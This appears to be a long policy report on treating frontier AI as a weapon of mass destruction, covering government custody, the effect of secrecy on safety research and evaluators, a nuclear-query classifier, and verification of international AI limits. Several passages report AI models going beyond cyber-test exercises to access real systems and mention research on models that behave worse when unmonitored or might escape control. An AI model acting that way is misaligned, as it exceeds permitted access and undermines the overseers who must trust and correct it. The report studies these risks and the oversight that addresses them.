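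Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that some kind of government project would take over the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies. He imagined a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the core researchers moving to a secure site. The United States had no such project in December 2026, though Hegseth's threat and the engineers inside the NSA were steps in that direction.

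The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants full public ownership. In October 2026 he argued that a few rich men should not control a technology that their own researchers think might kill everyone. Some readers thought he was calling for a bailout, like France's nationalisations of the 1980s, which paid owners generously. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. But the act no longer contains a power of seizure, and the Constitution requires compensation.

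His argument about power is stronger, because private executives do make decisions that affect millions of people who never chose them. But nationalisation in 2026 would have given the models to Trump and Hegseth, who had just tried to punish a company for refusing to allow mass surveillance. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would divide control instead. It would put half of every AI company's stock into a public fund and give the government a veto over harmful decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI*.

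In June 2026, Trump spoke of a "partnership" with the AI companies (Fortune, 2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks had just warned that direct government ownership could let officials rewrite history, watch citizens and reward approved behaviour, as in China (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On the left, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim opposed Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which they said Congress had passed for emergencies and national security (*Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*). Politicians who agree on little else share a fear that the government could own the models and use them without accountability.

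Another objection is that the government can seize shares and computers but cannot force engineers to keep working. Los Alamos lost most of its senior scientists to universities within about a year of the war's end. AI researchers could leave for competitors that pay very well, and those without clearances might have to. A seized model would still work without them, but it would soon fall behind.

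### What the military would gain and the public would lose

The best argument for military custody is that it protects model weights against theft by other states. The armed forces can keep the weights on isolated networks behind armed guards, and they have counterintelligence officers to watch the staff. A commercial developer has to connect its models to millions of customers, which gives attackers many more ways in.

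But government custody of software has failed badly before. The NSA developed EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, and kept it secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and two months later Russian attackers used it in the NotPetya attack. The military is also likely to make copies of an AI model for different commands and contractors, and each copy is another target. Custody would improve security most if the government held the only copy, but that would require closing the commercial service.

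Military custody would also add less control than it seems to. Claude Gov already comes close to it, since Anthropic supplies the model but cannot see what officials ask it. The contract limits the model's use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those limits. Owning the model would free the Pentagon from them and let it control how contractors trained the next version.

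Government ownership would deprive the public of a developer that can refuse the military's demands. Americans learned what the Pentagon wanted because Anthropic said no, talked to the press and went to court, where Judge Lin published the emails and memoranda in a 59-page order. If the military had owned Claude, an officer with the same doubts could have complained to an inspector general or a congressional committee, probably in secret and at some risk to their career. Courts would be unlikely to provide the same check. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

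Checks inside the Pentagon are also easy to weaken. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office by about half. A company that dismissed its safety testers would at least face questions from customers and investors, while a commander who used an unreliable model could classify the evidence.

Congress can still oversee military custody if the law gives it access. The 1946 act created a joint committee of both houses and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Members used this access in December 1960 to tour American nuclear bases in Europe. At one airfield they found bombs loaded on German aircraft, guarded by a single American soldier. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for the weapons in 1962, so that nobody could use them without a code. Congress has no comparable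 committee for AI, and Executive Order 14409 does not require agencies to show Congress their classified assessments of frontier models.

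## Effects on AI safety research

Anyone who holds a frontier model needs people who can tell whether it is safe. AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, check whether they deceive users or evade human control, and design safeguards. They work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and they build on each other's results. Treating frontier models as WMD would affect nearly all of these researchers, but some would lose much more than others.

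### How the controls would reach a researcher

Suppose an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa is a researcher at an American AI company, where she studies whether models behave worse when given signs that they are not being monitored. She experiments on the company's newest model, exchanges findings with a university group and publishes her results.

If the government classified the model, a foreign safety researcher studying it would need a security clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. Agencies can give foreigners with rare expertise limited access for a particular project, but under the rules for contractors, that access cannot include Top Secret information or Restricted Data. She would probably lose her project. An American colleague could apply to continue it but might wait most of a year for a Top Secret clearance. Both could still do theoretical work and experiment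 on older or open-weight models.

A clearance alone would not let the colleague see everything, because officials divide classified work into compartments and admit people only to the ones their work requires. Compartments would do little harm to a team that tests one model for one danger, but they would make comparing companies much harder. In a pilot study described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If each company's models were in a separate compartment, METR would need staff cleared for all four. Compartments could also hide a hazard from the people handling it, as they did at Oak Ridge.

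People with access to classified information must usually submit related writing for government review before they publish it, often for the rest of their lives. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected five former officials' challenge to this system. A cleared safety researcher could still share findings with other cleared staff, but review might delay a public paper about a model's flaw until after the company had replaced the model.

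Researchers outside the company would suffer most from losing the model itself. University groups usually study frontier models through the same online service as other customers, so they could no longer test the model's safeguards once the service closed. They could keep working on open-weight models, which are better for some purposes because researchers can examine and change the weights. But results from a weaker model might not hold for the strongest one.

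Testers from foreign governments would need a special agreement, and even a close ally might wait years for one. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, yet the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958.

Secrecy would also limit what researchers could do if they discovered wrongdoing. California's statute on frontier developers protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. If the evidence were classified, showing it to a state official without clearance could be a crime. An employee could still complain to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee who went to a newspaper could be imprisoned, because the Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures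 in the public interest. Congress could soften the effect by protecting AI researchers from retaliation, as it already protects workers at nuclear power plants and at the Energy Department's contractors when they report safety violations.

### Foreign researchers

Nationality rules would affect a large part of the American AI workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers who wrote the best papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

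The figures are a few years old, and a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, because many of these researchers have since become American citizens. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Because these researchers tend to stay, the effect of a restriction depends heavily on its legal form. The deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents, but a clearance rule excludes them until they become citizens.

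These numbers cover AI research in general, and the best evidence on safety research concerns joint papers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the foreign country where American safety researchers have the most co-authors, and that it has kept that position. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so a ban on such collaboration would do less damage than the loss of foreign staff.

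The export order of June 2026 put Anthropic's foreign staff under such a rule for at least two weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the restriction could also apply to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a controlled model. This is a particular problem for safety teams, which use strong models to grade other models' answers and to search transcripts for bad behaviour. A foreign researcher who never opened the model directly could still have been barred from using a monitoring tool that relied on it.

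### Errors that outsiders found

Critics of secrecy usually argue that outsiders find errors that developers miss, and that secrecy takes away the access to evidence and the freedom to publish that outsiders need to find them.

Outsiders found serious problems in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 an exercise to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic then conducted its own investigation. The test conditions had contributed to the problem because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does.

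Developers sometimes find an error because outsiders have asked for evidence. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company noticed relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's own staff identified all four cases, so outside scrutiny helped mainly by making them look again.

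METR also found a mistake in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no (METR, 2026). The reviewers thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to prove much even without the mistake. They would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone, but they accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A secret model would have few users who could supply such reports.

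Outsiders can be wrong too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, although people with inside information had been warning of rapid progress. But the premise about errors is well supported, because Anthropic corrected or investigated real problems after outsiders got involved.

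### Access without publication

METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly during 2026, but the public did not always see more of the evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing from it. They thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but examples it had withheld from the public made them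 think its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public report would have concluded.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked without payment over eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews at the company and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

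The redactions matter because the published evidence allows very different answers. METR's main estimate was that test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To accept METR's final figure of about two, readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for more people to examine it.

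Anthropic's August report had a similar gap between its public and private versions, which Brinsa compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it added that the pace might plausibly have doubled already, although it thought its central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not reveal how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models in use in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the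 company's early warning threshold.

When evidence is secret, the public depends on the reviewer's independence as well as its skill. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and works in a building that also houses some of their employees. METR had disclosed these ties itself. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a more independent reviewer would have no agreed standard to apply, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop such standards if it has to rely on opaque judgements.

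Nuclear weapons research is a partial counterexample, because outsiders with clearances have checked its secret work for decades. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on defence since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on ageing plutonium and agreed that the cores of most American warheads would last at least a century. The government published a short summary, which weakened one argument for replacing the warheads. Cleared reviewers can therefore correct secret claims and influence policy without publishing all their evidence. But weapons scientists had studied plutonium for sixty years by 2006, whereas AI safety researchers still disagree about what to measure.

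### What secrecy would change

Outsiders generally have no legal right to test AI models, so government secrecy would not take one away. Anthropic, largely for commercial reasons, decided what METR could see and publish. But their agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on them. A reviewer of classified evidence might not be allowed to disclose even that, and could be prosecuted for explaining why they disagreed with the official conclusion.

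Companies can also widen access faster than a clearance system could. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving METR staff nearly the same access as employees in October. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although the company could still require some redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had agreed to their review before this change and had to work without such access.

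A clearance requirement could end this arrangement, at least for a while. METR's American staff would have to apply for clearances, and most of its foreign staff would be excluded. METR also works with the UK AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, so it would have to keep classified findings from some of its partners.

A law on dangerous AI could require companies to admit evaluators, much as the select agent rules require laboratories to admit inspectors. Outside testers would then have access that no company could withdraw. Classifying models and test results would remove outsiders' access, but not every control associated with WMD would do so.

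### When safety findings help rivals or attackers

Some secrecy protects safety, because a method for making a model safer can also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The method makes a model less likely to give harmful answers and also better at following instructions. A government that shared an improved version with a rival might help the rival build a better product or weapon.

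Testing a model for dangerous abilities can also help people misuse them. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" used to improve results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A stronger technique of this kind could help an attacker use a dangerous ability that a model normally does not show. A detailed test for skill with pathogens can also guide a developer who wants to build a model with that skill, because it measures their progress.

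Outside testers may also be easier to steal from than the companies they test. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. The key gave no access to secret models, but evaluators who handle unreleased models and internal data are attractive targets.

These are good reasons to keep particular methods, test questions and data confidential, but much weaker reasons to hide the results. A tester can tell the public that a model broke out of a controlled test in a fifth of runs without explaining how. The METR dispute is harder to resolve because the evidence on research speed could help competitors, but readers also need it to judge the conclusion. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, which would widen scrutiny without giving the data to other companies.

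### A filter for nuclear questions

Some safety work would be impossible without access to official secrets. A company cannot easily judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because it does not know which details are important and still secret. People who know those details cannot simply explain them to the company's staff.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. NNSA experts spent a year trying to get dangerous information from Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list so that it could share it with Anthropic's staff without revealing the secrets behind it. Axios'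 *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had also been looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. It could not give the NNSA its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and the partners repeated the process to improve the results. Anthropic reports that in the published test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

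The result is limited evidence that false alarms are rare, because the test included few harmless prompts. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so the two percentages imply that about 73 per cent of the 300 prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2) and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have a fair chance of passing such a test without a false alarm, but it would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

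Anthropic found false alarms when it began using the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

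Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Outsiders can copy the general method, but they cannot check whether the NNSA's list covers the most dangerous questions. This limit is reasonable for nuclear weapons because attackers could learn from a published list what to avoid. The project worked without government custody of Claude or a clearance for every researcher because officials classified the nuclear facts but not the safety work based on them.

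### Sharing safety work with rivals

If researchers can separate safety work from the methods that make models more capable, governments can keep those methods secret without losing the benefits of cooperation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed something similar in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried that sharing science and code could intensify competition, but favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and monitor its plans and goals. Leading AI companies still published many of their best methods then, so he was describing how the field might stay partly open if it became more closed.

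Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation between rivals would advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give someone a chance to do damage. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on safety protocols and research into verifying claims about AI systems than on infrastructure or tests. For instance, companies in rival countries could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and when to report it, since neither would have to reveal how its models work. They could also agree on general standards for protecting model weights while keeping the details of their own defences secret.

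Sharing computers is riskier, because a partner could use them for other purposes or install a backdoor. The risk of joint testing depends on the subject. Rivals could, with little danger, measure how often models give false or biased answers, but a joint test of cyberattacks might reveal weaknesses in each country's networks. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and a shared technique may prove more useful for building models than anyone expected.

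Nuclear rivals have faced the same difficulty with safety devices. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Preventing unauthorised detonations in either country benefited both. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

This openness had limits. In the 1990s American officials declined to share such locks with China, partly because they feared revealing too much about US weapons. After 2001 they gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear arsenal, but not the locks. Civil nuclear work was easier to share. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how cooperation on nuclear science, power, safety and security followed the opening between the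 two countries in the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer eager to learn. Direct work between their weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese espionage.

Some AI safeguards are as easy to explain as the early locks on nuclear weapons. Anthropic could tell a Chinese developer that a second system should review conversations flagged by a nuclear filter, without sharing the NNSA's list of risk indicators. It would be harder to explain how it trains a model not to deceive users, because a useful explanation might also reveal how it trains the model in general.

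## Secrecy and the checking of international agreements

If rival states agreed to limit advanced AI, each would want to verify that the other was complying. Verification usually requires a state to show foreigners something it would rather hide. Treating AI as a weapon of mass destruction would make more information about it secret, which could make agreements harder to verify. But it could also concentrate the most capable models in a few government sites, which would leave inspectors less to search.

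### When an agreement is possible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model of two states to explain the difficulty. One state could secretly build a banned weapon, and the other wants to be sure that it has not. An agreement saves both states the cost of an arms race, but it lasts only if inspections make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. If the inspecting state learns too much about the other's defences, however, it may prefer to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the inspected state safe.

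In a simplified version with invented numbers, the inspected state would gain 30 billion dollars by cheating undetected and lose 20 billion if inspectors caught it. If p is the chance that they catch it, cheating brings an average gain of 30(1 − p) − 20p billion, or 30 − 50p. This falls to zero when p is 0.6, so inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation to make cheating unprofitable.

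The agreement is worth 10 billion more to the inspecting state than an arms race. But better inspections also reveal more military secrets. Suppose the state could gain 12p billion by breaking the agreement and exploiting those secrets, where p is the detection rate. It will keep the agreement as long as 12p is no more than 10, so p can be no higher than about 0.83. Any inspection system with a detection rate between 60 and 83 per cent would therefore work.

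Now suppose the inspected sites also contain war plans, so the secrets are worth 25p billion. The inspecting state would break the agreement if p rose above 0.4, but p must still be at least 0.6 to deter cheating. No agreement is possible, although both states would prefer one to an arms race. If satellites alone could detect 60 per cent of violations, the states could agree without admitting inspectors or exposing the war plans.

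In the full model, inspections never need to be perfect. If they revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could reach an agreement no matter how great the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict between openness and security contributed to the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its WMD programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated it would have learned how to reach him. He had reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

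### Counting material, chemicals and missiles

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a company's stock. A plant's operator declares how much uranium or plutonium it had at the start of a period, how much arrived and how much left. Inspectors measure what remains, and the operator has to explain any shortfall. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb, so inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

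States accepted these inspections partly because they reveal little about the rest of a country's defences. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that in 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but mentioned no military risk beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

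Accounting works only at sites that inspectors know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed secret facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which makes it easier for inspectors to investigate undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system, although any successful cheating would still be unknown.

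Chemical inspectors have a different problem, because chemical companies make many legitimate products and guard their recipes. Industry pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty allows what it calls managed access. A host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms that they choose. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so inspectors can find a nerve agent without learning what else the plant makes. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make a reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing banned is inside.

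Managed access matters most in challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice search of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member has requested one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), so it is unknown how well managed access would work against a government with something to hide.

The United States and the Soviet Union began with limits that satellites could check. In 1972 they capped missiles in fixed silos, which are visible from space. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles on mobile launchers. Satellites alone could not verify this ban because the launchers could move at night. American negotiators had first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but their own government concluded that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman,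 the solution was to give inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Later treaties extended inspections to long-range missiles. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) reports that they made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START I treaty. These arrangements depended on the parties' continuing consent. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the last such treaty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty has since expired.

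### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors who counted warheads under covers did not need to prove that the warheads were real, since a state that mounted a dummy would only use up part of its own allowance. A treaty on dismantling warheads would give states a reason to cheat, because a state could hand over a fake and keep the real one. Inspectors would then need to check that each warhead was real, but no nuclear state would let foreigners look inside one.

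Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. The inspectors must trust that the host has not rigged the device, and the host must trust that it records no secrets. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder to certify.

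*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to check warheads without taking the secret measurement. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In this method, inspectors compare each warhead with one they already accept as genuine, perhaps because they chose it at random from a deployed missile. The host secretly loads sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspectors randomly choose which set to use on which warhead, and a beam of neutrons then passes through each warhead into its detectors.

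If the warhead is genuine, its image and the negative add up to the same count everywhere, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake leaves a visible pattern. The host could prepare a special negative to match a fake, but would not know which warhead the inspectors would use it on. Slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. The evidence comes largely from computer simulations, and no treaty has used the method. The method is promising because the inspectors need to learn only whether two objects match.

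### The failed protocol on biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, after the exposure of the Soviet programme showed how badly the convention needed one. By spring 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected violations. In July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

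The US government thought the visits would detect too little. A laboratory can quickly destroy evidence of weapons work, so a visit that found none would prove little. The government also thought the visits could expose defence secrets and confidential business information. American drug companies had long opposed inspections that might reveal valuable microbes and production methods. The government also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment.

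In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial parts, to study the threat. Officials considered this lawful defensive research, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. Supporters of the protocol, including many European governments, argued that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this argument in principle, since it does not require inspections to be perfect. But it also explains the American refusal, because a government will reject inspections if they would expose its secrets before becoming thorough enough to deter others from cheating.

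### What inspectors could count in AI

Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether states agree to limit a technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy rely on it. They studied 24 technologies and found almost no agreements on those that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone".

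This prediction is more convincing for AI in general than for the largest training runs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, argues that building superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI work because it would require the largest data centres.

| | What inspectors could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production records, serial numbers and owners | Chips sold before tracking began |
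| Electricity | Large, steady demand | Private generators, or chips behind a factory's meter |
| Data centres | Cooling equipment that satellites can see | Small sites that look like ordinary buildings |
| Training runs | Logs, power use and repeats of declared work | Runs at undeclared sites |
| Algorithms | Code at declared companies | Code kept elsewhere |
| Research ideas | Little, apart from what people say or write | Ideas that nobody reports |

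Chips are the best starting point for checking an agreement. Unlike plutonium in a processing plant, they are separate objects, so inspectors can count them without measurement error. Very few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

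Existing chips are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. One survey of large data centres had located only 15 per cent of the total.

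Satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, because such a site needs about 10 megawatts and distinctive cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that tried to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Powering them secretly would be difficult but not impossible. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

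Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about as much power as 20 American homes. Unlike most businesses, such a site runs day and night, so it stands out if it has its own meter. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used a similar approach against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It compared the power entering parts of the grid with customers' meter readings, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

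The electricity used by AI chips behind the meter of a large factory would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit sites that could host them. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace safety inspectors make. The estimate leaves out sites with their own generators. It also relies on detailed grid data, which a rival government would have to agree to share.

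An AI system's harmful abilities are harder to measure than hardware. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the INF Treaty could distinguish two similar-looking Soviet missiles by their warheads. No comparable instrument can show in advance what harm an AI system might cause.

### Proposals for checking limits on AI

Baker's early and fairly hopeful 2023 study considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would check this training through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. For example, states might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

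The preparation would be substantial. Engineers would need to develop an affordable way to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Governments would need to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Three years later, much of the technical work was still unfinished.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) addresses the harder task of checking a ban on research. Researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

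Many of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists therefore depend on people and records. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum, interview researchers and obtain international search warrants. Software could review the code of declared AI companies and report only violations, much as chemical inspectors may test only for listed substances. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms like those governments use for classified material, so that inspectors could be sure the researchers were not running a second project.

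Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in training runs on large, monitored clusters. A secret team could still invent a better method, but using it on those clusters would risk exposure. Inspecting training runs would be one of the most valuable checks, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and producing a frontier model requires a large cluster even with a good method.

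Scher assumes that inspectors have already found the vast majority of AI chips, and informally guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Secret data centres are the most serious gap, and they will become more dangerous as AI systems take over research, because a project with few human researchers has few potential whistleblowers.

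In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a limit on training should end, assuming that NATO's members and China have signed the agreement and comply mainly to protect their reputations. The first term would last five years, while a new organisation worked out what would make further development safe. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

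States can easily check whether a fixed end date has passed, but the date gives little indication of whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better indication but is harder to prove, and Finke leaves open how much would be enough. Secrecy would make progress even harder to prove, because a state that classified its safety tests could not use them to persuade the other members.

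### What WMD treatment would change

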